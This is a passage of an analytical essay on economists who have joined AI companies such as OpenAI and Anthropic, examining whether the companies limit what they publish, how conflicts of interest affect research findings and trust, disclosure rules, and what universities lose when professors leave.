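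Some well-known academics have returned to their universities. Fei-Fei Li returned to Stanford in 2018 after less than two years at Google. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, spent two years on leave at OpenAI and returned in 2024. Among economists, Steven Tadelis went back to Berkeley after working at eBay, and later took leave again to work for Amazon, but Hal Varian stayed at Google for about two decades. These few cases don't show how often academics return.

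Economists who return to a university would miss the company's usage data more than its computers. An economist who has spent two years studying millions of private conversations with Claude may find it hard to go back to the summaries that Anthropic publishes. Unvested shares are another reason to stay. Tenure is a reason to return, and a theorist like Jones can do much of his research without the company's data or computers.

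Of the four economists, Chatterji has been away the longest and will probably be the first to test the prediction.

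## Are company economists free to publish unwelcome findings?

An economist at an AI company can publish many papers and still be unable to publish a particular result, so counting papers doesn't show whether economists are free to publish unwelcome findings. Better evidence comes from former employees, the few rules the companies have made public, and the bad news they have chosen to release. Most of the complaints are about OpenAI. Nobody has reported a dispute over anything written by Imas, Jones or Korinek, but there has been little time for one to arise.

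### Banning, delaying and not asking

Suppose an economist at an AI company finds that call centres that bought the company's AI agents hired a fifth fewer beginners over the next year than similar call centres that didn't. The economist writes a paper and wants to publish it.

A manager could ban a paper, but that would leave a draft, an author who knows about the ban, and probably some emails, any of which might reach a journalist.

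The company could also delay an unwelcome paper. A lawyer might want to check that it doesn't identify customers, the press office might prefer to wait until after a product launch, and a colleague might ask for one more test. Each request may be reasonable, but if together they take a year, the paper will describe AI models that customers have stopped using, and Congress may already have voted on the issue.

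Or the team could have decided in January to study how much time AI saves office workers, and nobody would have looked at the call centres. There would then be no draft to suppress and no author to complain, and the company could truthfully say it has never suppressed a paper. Every research group turns down most of the questions it could study, so outsiders will struggle to tell a biased choice from an ordinary one.

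### Tom Cunningham's farewell message

The best-known complaint is from Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that the message became public because sources described it to the magazine WIRED, which also heard that at least one other team member had left in recent months.

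WIRED's sources also made the broader allegation that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and preferred results like its finding that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore cites an anonymous economist who used to collaborate with OpenAI and alleged that it increasingly published work glorifying its own technology. Landymore also writes that Cunningham compared the team to a "propaganda arm", but this is Landymore's paraphrase and is harsher than the words WIRED's sources passed on.

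No one has named a paper that OpenAI held back or said what such a paper found. The complaint is mostly that the team's purpose has drifted, which is more like choosing its research questions than blocking publication of its findings.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. That doesn't quite answer the complaint, because a team can grow while covering fewer topics. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he didn't want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". In Landymore's account, Kwon wanted the company to build solutions as well as publish research on problems. This is a sensible attitude for an executive, but it could also give a manager a reason to hold back a paper on job losses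 until the company had a remedy to announce with it, which might take years.

When Miles Brundage, who ran a group studying how ready the world was for advanced AI, left OpenAI in October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the company's economists would move under Chatterji. OpenAI said it hoped Chatterji's research would help people "maximize the benefits of AI as an economic driver" and prepare for the challenges. An early result was a 2025 productivity report, which OpenAI announced in the global affairs section of its website. According to the announcement, ChatGPT was saving teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state workers 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. A team with these goals could publish mostly good news even if no one censored its work.

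Landymore cites the September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT as an example of suspiciously favourable work, but Cunningham was one of its seven authors. Its main finding, that over 70% of messages had nothing to do with paid work, is also a weak selling point for business customers. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, lists earlier jobs as an economist at Facebook and Twitter, so he had seen corporate research before he joined OpenAI.

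### Pamela Mishkin and Zoë Hitzig

Mishkin's departure in May 2026 is weaker evidence of censorship. Mishkin, the former head of the economics team, has since criticised how AI companies think about work, but Tiku doesn't report her saying that OpenAI stopped her from publishing anything.

Mishkin said more to New York magazine, which interviewed eight former employees of AI labs for an article in October. 经叔's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews on the news site Huxiu, reports her view that debates about AI safety have long focused on either immediate problems, such as discrimination, or the remote prospect of human extinction, and neglected the economic shocks that fall between them. She expects the transition to be painful and wants to make it gentler. At least one of the eight thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better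 outside the companies. The account doesn't attribute this view to anyone, but Mishkin seems the most likely source.

Her objection is about which questions get attention. A month after she left, OpenAI invited outside economists to propose studies of whether firms were redesigning jobs around AI. That is close to the evidence she told Tiku was needed, so the company hasn't ruled the subject out.

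Another author of the ChatGPT study, the economist Zoë Hitzig, resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026 because the company had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes the essay she then published in the New York Times, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

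She didn't object to advertising in principle, since the models are expensive to run. She worried that people tell a chatbot very private things, and that advertising based on them could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand" (CNN, 2026). OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not show conversations to advertisers.

Hitzig resigned over a product, and no paper was involved, so hers is not a case of an economist being silenced. Her essay does share one point with Mishkin's criticism. She wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

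### The papers sent to Brad Carson

The claim that comes closest to describing an outright ban is from Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa. He told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry had told them they could not publish.

He declined to name the firms, so the claim is almost impossible to check. The employers may not have been AI labs, and the papers may not have been about economics. Some may have contained trade secrets or been of poor quality.

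Carson chairs a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Its backers include Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms, so he has a reason not to embarrass Anthropic if it was one of the employers. But the group supports candidates who favour AI regulation, and stories of corporate censorship help that cause. His claim is reason enough to ask the companies about their rules, but it can't show how often they block papers.

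Carson finds the practice unsurprising. He said that Exxon wouldn't let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change, and that he didn't really blame companies, which are "not in the business of truth-telling". But Exxon's scientists published dozens of peer-reviewed papers on the climate. When Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared these with the company's newspaper advertisements in 2017, they found that most of the papers accepted that humans were causing global warming, while most of the advertisements cast doubt on it. Exxon could tolerate unwelcome findings in journals that few voters read because it used advertisements to tell many more people the opposite.

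### The rules in writing

OpenAI, at least, has an internal publication policy. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he wanted "more freedom to publish". He found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of the policy, but the limits had become too much for him. He is a better witness than WIRED's anonymous sources because he complained under his own name and knew the rules well. He seems to describe delay and attrition, and doesn't mention a particular ban.

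OpenAI has published terms for outside economists, but not its policy for staff. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange. Each project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved data under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and send anything they want to publish through "the agreed OpenAI review path".

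OpenAI's review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Anyone who lends out private data would want to check the first three, but the fourth is vaguer. OpenAI could use it to correct a misleading comparison, or to ask researchers to discuss the benefits of AI in a paper about layoffs. The published terms set no deadline for the review and don't specify who decides if the researcher and the company disagree. Each project has to produce something in writing, but a memo is enough. OpenAI calls the terms preliminary, so the signed contracts may be clearer.

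OpenAI also chooses the projects, partly by how well they fit its own priorities. But those priorities include questions whose answers could reflect badly on the company, such as which occupations AI is displacing, who isn't benefiting, and whether AI is concentrating power in a few firms.

The first group of projects will be a decent test. OpenAI lists 14 of them, run by 19 researchers. One of the researchers is Kadeem Noray, who with Miserocchi and Wu measured how much less people publish after joining big technology firms. OpenAI asked for projects lasting two to twelve months and planned to choose them by the end of July 2026, so most should be finished by the autumn of 2027. It should then be possible to count how many led to a public paper, and how many of those papers reported unwelcome findings.

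Google DeepMind's publication rules are known mainly from the press. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Imas published a long paper within months of joining, so the embargo probably doesn't apply to most economics papers.

Exit agreements can also discourage criticism. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused in 2024 and kept his shares in the end, according to 经叔. After the press reported on the practice that May, OpenAI dropped it and released former staff from the agreement. At the higher share price, the professor in the earlier invented example would have had almost $500,000 at stake after one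 year, which few people would risk to complain about a delayed paper.

Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, but it is unclear whether that would cover a dispute over wage statistics.

Former staff can evidently criticise OpenAI, since Hitzig's essay appeared two days after she resigned and Mishkin has given interviews. But ordinary confidentiality terms probably still prevent former employees from publishing analyses that the company did not release.

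### Earlier cases at Facebook and Google

Facebook is the usual example of a company that withheld findings about harm. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. Facebook's researchers had surveyed teenagers about Instagram, which the company owns, and reported in a 2019 slide that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

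Facebook replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. It said the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. That may be a fair reading, but outsiders could debate it only because of the leak. Facebook released the slides, with its own notes, after the Journal had described them.

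Facebook's researchers had at least looked for harm. An executive might conclude from the episode that it is safer not to look, because research that was never done can't be leaked. Nobody has leaked comparable economic research from an AI lab, which is mildly reassuring. But about two years passed between the 2019 slide and the Journal's article, so a study that an AI company shelved in 2025 might not surface until 2027.

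In 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's research on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper she had written with several others or take the Google employees' names off it. The paper was about the risks of large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru lost her job in the argument that followed, although Google maintained that she had resigned. The paper still came out a few months later, because some of its authors worked at the University of Washington and Google had no authority over them. An economist at an AI lab who writes with university colleagues has some of the same protection, unless the paper depends on the company's data.

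### Bad news the companies have published

Anthropic has made the broadest promise to publish. When it set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, it said the goal was to tell the world what it was learning about the challenges of advanced AI. In the institute's research agenda, Anthropic promises to study AI's effects from inside the company and publish the findings. It wants to share as much information "as we can", so the company still decides how much to share. Clark has said that the research is useful even when its findings about AI are negative.

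The company has kept the promise at least some of the time. In 2026 it reported that two-thirds of the business customers it interviewed were hiring less because of AI, and that junior staff had become a much smaller share of its own technical recruits.

OpenAI has done this too. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper that Mishkin wrote with three others, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. Molly Kinder pointed out in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that OpenAI had published its ratings of how exposed each task was. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used those ratings to find the 19% employment gap among young workers, so OpenAI supplied data essential to the best-known evidence that AI may be hurting them. But it did so more than two years before Cunningham left, and he complained that things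 had changed.

What counts as unwelcome also differs between companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of scaring people to get regulation that would suit it. Whether or not that is fair, an optimistic report on jobs from Anthropic's economists is more awkward for the company than a pessimistic one, which supports what Amodei already says.

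In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in a long essay on X that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described this as in sharp tension with the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. McCrory was describing the present, so his claim doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's forecast. Still, few corporate economists publicly undercut their chief executive's most famous forecast, and the essay is probably the best sign that Anthropic's economists have some freedom.

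Publishing the finding that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment isn't the hardest test of company economists' freedom, because that finding is good for an AI company's sales. A finding that Claude saves most businesses very little money would be harder to release, because it would embarrass both the sales staff and the chief executive.

Chatterji argues for publishing quickly, so that governments get results while they can still use them. If he is right that the time for decisions is short, delaying a paper does nearly as much damage as banning it, and OpenAI has a strong reason to keep its own reviews brief. But a report published outside the journals doesn't go through their referees, so the only people who have checked it before publication may be the author's colleagues.

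In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists also explain how they choose their subjects. They start from a strong belief that AI is transformational, and their topics range from layoffs to "realistic scenarios for expanded human agency". They say they don't want to overclaim or be the only source of truth. An economist who suspected that AI was a fairly ordinary technology would probably have chosen different topics.

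### Researchers who haven't joined yet

Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks the companies influence research by people they don't employ. He told Tiku that just knowing tech companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and which policies they recommend. He said most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic".

A doctoral student in that position might drop a chapter on the market power of AI companies and write about productivity instead. No company would have done anything wrong, and the student might not notice the reason for the switch. But Casper is describing the mood on one floor of one university, and ambition can also push people towards useful subjects that companies recruit for, such as AI safety. Researchers could start by comparing the topics of students who later apply to AI labs with those of similar students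 who don't, though this couldn't show whether the interest or the ambition came first.

Casper has vowed never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept research money that came from an AI lab through a third party. He said that AI research was hard to do without some connection to something questionable. Such funding may affect findings even when nobody edits a paper, and economists have tried to measure this effect separately.

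### Jones at the Federal Reserve

Chad Jones joined the Federal Reserve's AI task force the month after he joined Anthropic, which raises the question of whether he can be independent of the company in a government role. Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert, which presumably means that he speaks for himself, not the company.

That makes clear whose views he is giving, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic still employs him while he advises the Fed, and the value of any shares he has would still depend on the company's fortunes, which the Fed's decisions can affect. If AI makes workers much more productive, the economy may be able to grow faster without inflation, which some economists see as a reason to keep interest rates lower. Low rates tend to help companies that borrow heavily or expect most of their profits years from now, as AI companies do. So an economist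 at an AI company could sincerely give advice that was also good for his employer.

There is a good case for having Jones anyway. Few economists know as much about growth and AI, and a central bank that excluded everyone with ties to the industry would lose some of the best-informed people. Jones also wrote about the subject for years before Anthropic hired him, so if the Fed publishes his advice, anyone can compare it with his earlier work.

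Confidentiality may be the bigger difficulty. Suppose Anthropic had unpublished data suggesting that its customers were about to cut hiring sharply. The task force would want to know, but Jones might be the only member who knew, and his duties to Anthropic could prevent him from telling the others. A professor with no ties to the company wouldn't have the data. If Jones served on the task force as Anthropic's representative, the Fed could at least ask him for the data.

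## Does company money change economists' findings, or trust in them?

Nobody has yet compared the findings of AI companies' economists with those of professors studying the same question. The closest research is on central banks, which employ hundreds of economists and often ask them whether the banks' own policies worked.

### Central bankers judging their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought huge amounts of bonds to push down long-term interest rates and revive spending. Economists call this quantitative easing, or QE. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) collected 54 studies of QE's effects on output or inflation in the United States, Britain and the euro area. They found that about 60% of the studies' authors worked at central banks.

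All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, meaning one that chance is unlikely to explain, but only half of the academic papers did. Teams of only central bankers put the peak effect about 0.7 percentage points higher than teams with none, a big gap when the average estimate was 1.6%. They also used more positive adjectives in their summaries.

Central bankers who reported larger effects went on to better jobs. An estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with rising about half a rank, where a full rank is, for example, the step from economist to senior economist. This result is based on only 33 cases, and Fabo and colleagues don't claim that the findings caused the promotions. They also surveyed 24 central banks and found that management at nine of them reviewed every research paper before release.

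The German Bundesbank is an exception because its leaders publicly opposed QE. Its economists found smaller effects on output than academics did, as one would expect if staff lean towards their bosses' views. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated that effect.

Central bankers did not assess their own bank's programme more favourably than another country's, though few papers covered more than one country. This weakens the idea that they were defending their employer. Another possible explanation is that people who believe in central bank policy are more likely to work at a central bank. An AI company that recruits economists who expect AI to transform the economy could likewise end up with similarly slanted research without pressuring anyone.

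### The argument over outliers

Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that a few very large estimates produced the result. If five estimates of an effect are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the average is 2, although the typical estimate is 1. When they used methods that give extreme estimates less weight, the gap between central bankers and academics shrank by half or more. The gap could have been due to chance in most versions of their analysis, though the difference in tone remained.

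Their reanalysis also shows that the comparison of significant effects on output used only 41 estimates. The overall averages imply that about ten of these came from academics, so "half" means about five estimates.

Weale and Wieladek disclosed that they had written one of the 54 papers while working at the Bank of England. That paper reported one of the five largest peak effects on output, so they were in effect arguing that their own paper should get less weight.

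Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied in a follow-up, also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, that the large estimates weren't mistakes. Most came from papers in respectable journals, and central bankers had quoted several in speeches. The ten largest peak effects on output all came from papers with at least one central banker as an author. Roughly three-quarters of all the estimates came from such papers, so this would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The follow-up also compared the two groups at 152 points, from the lowest estimates to the highest. Central bankers' estimates were higher at 151 of them, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

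The direction of the gap is therefore fairly believable, but the estimate of its size is unreliable. The gap could be larger at AI companies because, unlike central banks, they sell the products their economists study and pay those economists in shares.

### Other evidence on sponsors

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, found only one other economics study that measured how conflicts of interest affect published estimates. In that study, estimates of how much public spending boosted the economy were a third higher in government-funded projects than in unfunded ones.

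Medicine has far more evidence. Barrios and colleagues combined 53 studies of industry sponsorship and calculated that if half of independent studies favoured a product, about 58% of sponsored studies would. The figure was 56% for randomised trials, where researchers usually have to commit to a plan in advance, and 96% for observational studies, which look for patterns in existing records.

That last figure is so high that it warrants caution, but observational studies would plausibly do worse because they require researchers to make more choices. Research on AI companies' usage data is mostly observational. Google and Anthropic define "automation" differently, and a choice like that can determine whether a report sounds reassuring.

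Conflicts of interest don't always lead to bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage*, DellaVigna and Hermle checked whether newspapers and magazines gave better reviews to films from studios that shared their owner, and found no sign of it. But readers can check a review by watching the film, while hardly anyone can check an analysis of private conversations.

### An experiment on trust

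Barrios and colleagues, including the Chicago economist Luigi Zingales, also tested how much readers' trust in a paper falls when they learn of a conflict of interest. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, one drawn from the top of the profession.

Each person read short descriptions of research findings, such as that a ride-sharing company had brought a city more benefits than costs. They rated how much they believed each finding, from "not at all" to "completely". They then learned something about the study, such as that the data belonged to a company in the industry, and reported how this changed their trust. These disclosures were assigned at random, so differences in how trust changed should reflect what was disclosed and not who read it.

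| What readers learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company supplying the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The author of a paper saying chief executives are underpaid was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| The author had a consulting fee from an interested company | −40% |
| The author had a research grant from an interested company | −34% |
| The data were private and the result favoured the industry | −27% |
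| The data were private and the result did not favour the industry | −13% |
| The author had already written a book taking the same view | −12% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| The company supplying the data had given up its right to review the paper | +12% |

Control over the paper affected readers' trust more than money did. Readers trusted an author 37% less if the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee, and only 44% less if the fee was $1 million. OpenAI's terms for outside economists, which include company data and a review before publication, are close to the arrangement readers trusted least.

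Economists were also more lenient toward papers in their own field. When an author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company in a merger case, competition specialists marked the paper down by 23% and finance specialists by 39%. When the paper was about a trading strategy, finance specialists were more lenient than competition specialists.

### From lost trust to a 39% discount

Across the survey, disclosing a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average. The more widely quoted 39% is an estimate of how much less a conflicted paper is worth than an identical paper without the conflict. It is larger because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts, so their trust is lower before they see any disclosure. The formula is:

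discount = r ÷ (1 − λ × (1 − r))

Here r is the loss of trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts. Barrios and colleagues set λ at 0.39 because they found a potential conflict in 39% of the papers published in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, between 2019 and 2023. With r at 0.28, the discount also happens to be 39%.

A critique on ProMarket, a University of Chicago website about competition and business power, questions the assumption about how common conflicts are. That assumption affects the discount, which would be 30% if readers expected conflicts in 10% of papers and 56% if they expected them in 70%.

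The percentages also depend on the researchers' decision to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall, so the ranking of the conflicts is more reliable than the exact figures. Only 18% of the top economists they contacted and 8% of the others replied, and people who worry about conflicts may have been more likely to reply. None of the economics examples had an author employed by the company under study, as Imas, Jones and Korinek now are.

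Economists' survey answers may also differ from their behavior. Papers with potential conflicts got about as many citations as other papers in the *American Economic Review* and in a second journal. In medicine, *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work* found that an author's earlier article lost citations after the author disclosed a conflict, so some researchers act on their doubts.

Zingales had published on economists' conflicts ten years before the survey. By its own results, readers should trust it slightly less for that reason.

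### Uber's economists

Uber paid well-known academics and gave them private data before the AI companies did. In 2015 Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist who had chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote a paper about Uber's drivers with Jonathan Hall, the company's head of policy research. Krueger told The Daily Princetonian (2015) that he thought Uber wanted someone who understood labour economics. The paper found that drivers valued the flexible hours and that their hourly earnings, before subtracting the costs of running a car, compared well with taxi drivers' earnings.

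Uber had paid Krueger $100,000, according to Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022), which followed a leak of company files. When the paper appeared in a prestigious working paper series, it disclosed that he had consulted for Uber while writing the first draft, but not how much he earned. Readers in the trust experiment cared much more about whether there was a fee than about its size, so omitting the amount may not have misled the paper's readers much.

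Krueger said his contract gave him full control over what he wrote. But the World Economics Association's *How UBER Money Dominates and Distorts Economic Research on Ride–Hailing Platforms* points out that no such statement covered Hall, who worked for Uber and owned shares in it.

Uber paid €100,000 for a similar study in France, according to *The Best Economists Uber Could Buy*, a hostile account in The Nation. The Financial Times drew on the study to describe Uber as a way out of the poor suburbs, but didn't mention that Uber had sponsored it. The newspaper's figures for drivers' income also left out their costs.

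Uber's later academic partners worked unpaid, according to a magazine article reposted by REDEF. The company didn't need to pay them, because by then Hall was getting dozens of requests a week from academics who wanted to work with its data. Uber could choose among them and turned down Richard Thaler, who had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2017. It may have had an ordinary reason for refusing him, but economists without access couldn't check the published papers or write a proper reply, as a critic complained on ProMarket.

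None of this shows that anyone falsified a result. In 2018, Uber's economists also helped publish the awkward finding that men driving for the company earned about 7% more an hour than women. The paper attributed the gap to things like driving speed and experience, which reflected better on Uber than discrimination would have.

### How honest studies can mislead

Suppose an AI company's economists carry out ten studies of what happens to junior hiring at firms that buy its software. Each covers a different group of firms, and each is honest and competent. The changes in hiring, compared with similar firms that didn't buy the software, are:

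−11%, −9%, −8%, −7%, −5%, −4%, −2%, 0%, +2% and +4%

The average across all the studies is a fall of 4%. If the company publishes only the three studies that found no fall, their average is a rise of 2%. A referee could check those three papers and find no mistakes, and a careful reader who combined them would become more confident in the wrong answer.

If the company also released the study that found a 2% fall, the published average would still be a rise of 1%. Publishing some unwelcome findings is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the published studies are a fair sample. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many studies the company had started.

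University research is also published selectively. Journals prefer clear results, so many studies that find nothing go unpublished. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes a review of 409 studies of interest-rate policy, in which suspiciously many results had only just passed the test for statistical significance. But a professor can usually publish a striking result whichever side it helps, and rival professors want different answers. A company's choice of what to publish is more likely to favor one side.

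The choice of research questions and access to data can tilt the published evidence in the same way. A company that prefers to share data with researchers it knows and likes will get more favorable papers without asking for any changes, and a researcher who hopes to use the data again next year has a reason to be tactful. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language AI, warns that universities' need for companies' data and computing power leaves them vulnerable to this kind of influence.

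Shares give an economist a stake in the company's success that a consultant on a fixed fee doesn't have. This stake probably influences research in subtler ways than faked results, since one paper on wages will hardly move the share price of a trillion-dollar company. An economist who wants the company to do well may check unwelcome results more times than welcome ones. Each check is legitimate, but the extra checks make the unwelcome results more likely to fail one.

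### Ties in research on technology and AI

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how common company ties are, but not how much they change findings about AI and the economy. The most detailed, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), found that half of the social media papers in its sample had ties to industry, although only one in five disclosed any. Once the researchers also counted the ties of editors and reviewers, only about one in five papers looked independent.

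Papers with company ties also covered a different mix of topics, which is consistent with companies influencing what researchers study. Those papers had more impact, but not necessarily because of the ties, since well-known scientists may attract both company money and attention.

There is less research on AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that urged governments to base AI rules on scientific evidence, and found that the article didn't disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies. This is only one article, and its critics chose it because they disagreed with it.

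Researchers also differ over what they need to declare. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but not all of them mention past funding, special access to data or work with company staff.

### What economists have to disclose

The American Economic Association (AEA) tightened its rules in January 2012, after the documentary *Inside Job* embarrassed the profession. In the film, an interviewer questioned Frederic Mishkin, a former Federal Reserve governor, about a favourable report on Iceland's financial stability. He had been paid $124,000 for the report two years before the country's banks collapsed.

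AEA's *Disclosure Policy* requires anyone who submits an article to one of the association's journals to say who paid for the research. Each author must also name any interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years, even if the money had nothing to do with the article. Help in kind, such as access to data, counts too. In AEA's *Disclosure Examples*, an economist writing about tax rates has to declare a grant for other work from a pro-market foundation, but an economist writing about family planning doesn't have to declare religious beliefs.

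The rules require economists to disclose who paid them, but not how much. They also cover only the past, so an economist who hopes to get a job at an AI company has nothing to declare until the company pays them, even though readers in the trust experiment reacted strongly to an author who wanted a board seat. A professor who returns to a university can stop listing the company's pay after three years.

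Disclosures give few details about the terms on which a company shared its data. Barrios and colleagues found that disclosures typically mention a right to review the paper but don't explain whether the company could delay or block it. The AEA says it publishes papers only if people other than the authors can get the data. Even so, about a fifth of the *American Economic Review* papers that Barrios and colleagues examined relied on data whose owner, a company or a public body, decides who may use them.

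Few economists think the system works. Only 2% of those in the survey believed that their colleagues disclose conflicts properly.

The rules are binding only for the AEA's own journals. Another economists' association, WEAI, modelled its *Disclosure Policy* on the AEA's, but it only urges members to follow the same principles in newspaper articles, broadcasts and testimony to lawmakers. AI companies publish much of their economists' work on their own websites, where no journal's rules apply, though readers of a report on Anthropic's website can at least see who paid for it.

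## What do universities and the public lose, and what could limit the loss?

A professor who joins an AI company usually stops teaching and takes on no new doctoral students. Lawmakers also lose someone they could ask about AI without wondering whether a company was paying for the answer. Apart from the papers these professors no longer write, the best-measured loss is the effect on students, but the study that measured it covers professors of AI, not economists.

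### Start-ups that graduates never founded

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, asked whether a university's students go on to found fewer AI companies after its AI professors leave. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors and found 4,086 profiles. Between 2004 and 2018, 211 of these professors at North American universities moved to a company or added a company job to their university one. Of the 211, 149 joined companies and 62 set up their own. One professor left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018. Carnegie Mellon University lost the most, 16, all of them tenured.

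Gofman and Jin identified the students through Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, which listed 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded an AI company. They calculated what share of each university's AI professors had left in the six years before each class graduated, and checked whether universities that lost more professors then produced fewer founders than their past records would suggest. Comparing each university with itself accounts for lasting advantages, such as Stanford's closeness to investors.

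Only the departures of tenured professors made a clear difference. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(1 + founders) = what is normal for that university and year − 2.6 × share of AI professors lost per year

One standard deviation in that share is 0.02. For the average university in the sample, which had seven AI professors, an increase of that size means losing a little under one professor over six years. The equation then gives a fall of about 5% in one plus the number of founders. The average university produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so one plus that number falls from 1.67 to about 1.58, a loss of about one founder every twelve years.

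Graduates who did found companies also raised less money. A one standard deviation increase in tenured departures four to six years before graduation was associated with a 20% drop in early funding, or $1.66 million for the average start-up. This estimate is suspiciously large. The same equation implies that losing one tenured professor from a group of seven over those three years would reduce later funding for its graduates' start-ups by about 60%, although most of the founders would never have met the professor. Crunchbase had funding amounts for only 276 AI start-ups, so the true effect could be much smaller.

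Professors' departures one to three years before a class graduated had no clear effect on the number of founders. Gofman and Jin think this is because students who were already enrolled had time to learn from the professor, unlike those who arrived later. The overall effect was stronger for professors of deep learning, then the newest part of the field, and was clear only among students with master's degrees and doctorates. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, which summarises an early draft, also reports an effect on undergraduates, but in the paper's 2022 version that effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

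Researchers can't randomly assign professors to industry jobs, so Gofman and Jin had to rule out other explanations. Graduates of the same universities founded as many other software companies as before, so the universities weren't getting worse overall. Most founders had moved to another city, which makes a local slump an unlikely explanation. Doctoral students with prestigious fellowships kept enrolling, so the best applicants don't seem to have gone elsewhere.

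Recruitment is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. If companies are especially keen on one department, they may hire its professors first and its graduates later, and a graduate with a good job offer has less reason to start a company. Gofman and Jin, whose study appeared in the Journal of Finance in 2024, doubt that this would take four to six years. But a professor who sets up a company lab may well need a few years before hiring many people from the old department. Gofman and Jin still consider lost knowledge the most consistent explanation, which seems about right, though it isn't proven.

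An economist who leaves won't affect how many AI companies students start, but the explanation about lost knowledge could still apply. A doctoral student who arrived in Virginia in autumn 2026 to study the economics of AI would have found Korinek on leave, and few other departments have anyone with similar expertise.

### Supervisors and open research

张 reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the knock-on effects of this year's departures are far more serious than most people realise. A department can hire a lecturer to cover a professor's courses for a year, but replacing a supervisor is harder. A student three years into a thesis on AI and hiring needs someone who knows the data, can spot a bad idea early and will write a reference that other universities trust. If the supervisor leaves for two years, the student may have to change topic or finish with less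 help.

This also affects undergraduates, because doctoral students do a sizable part of the teaching. AI companies also hire doctoral students before they finish. The Information describes how Naomi Saphra, about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, would have to consider how likely applicants were to stay as well as how good they were. A professor who chooses students this way may reject the most able applicants.

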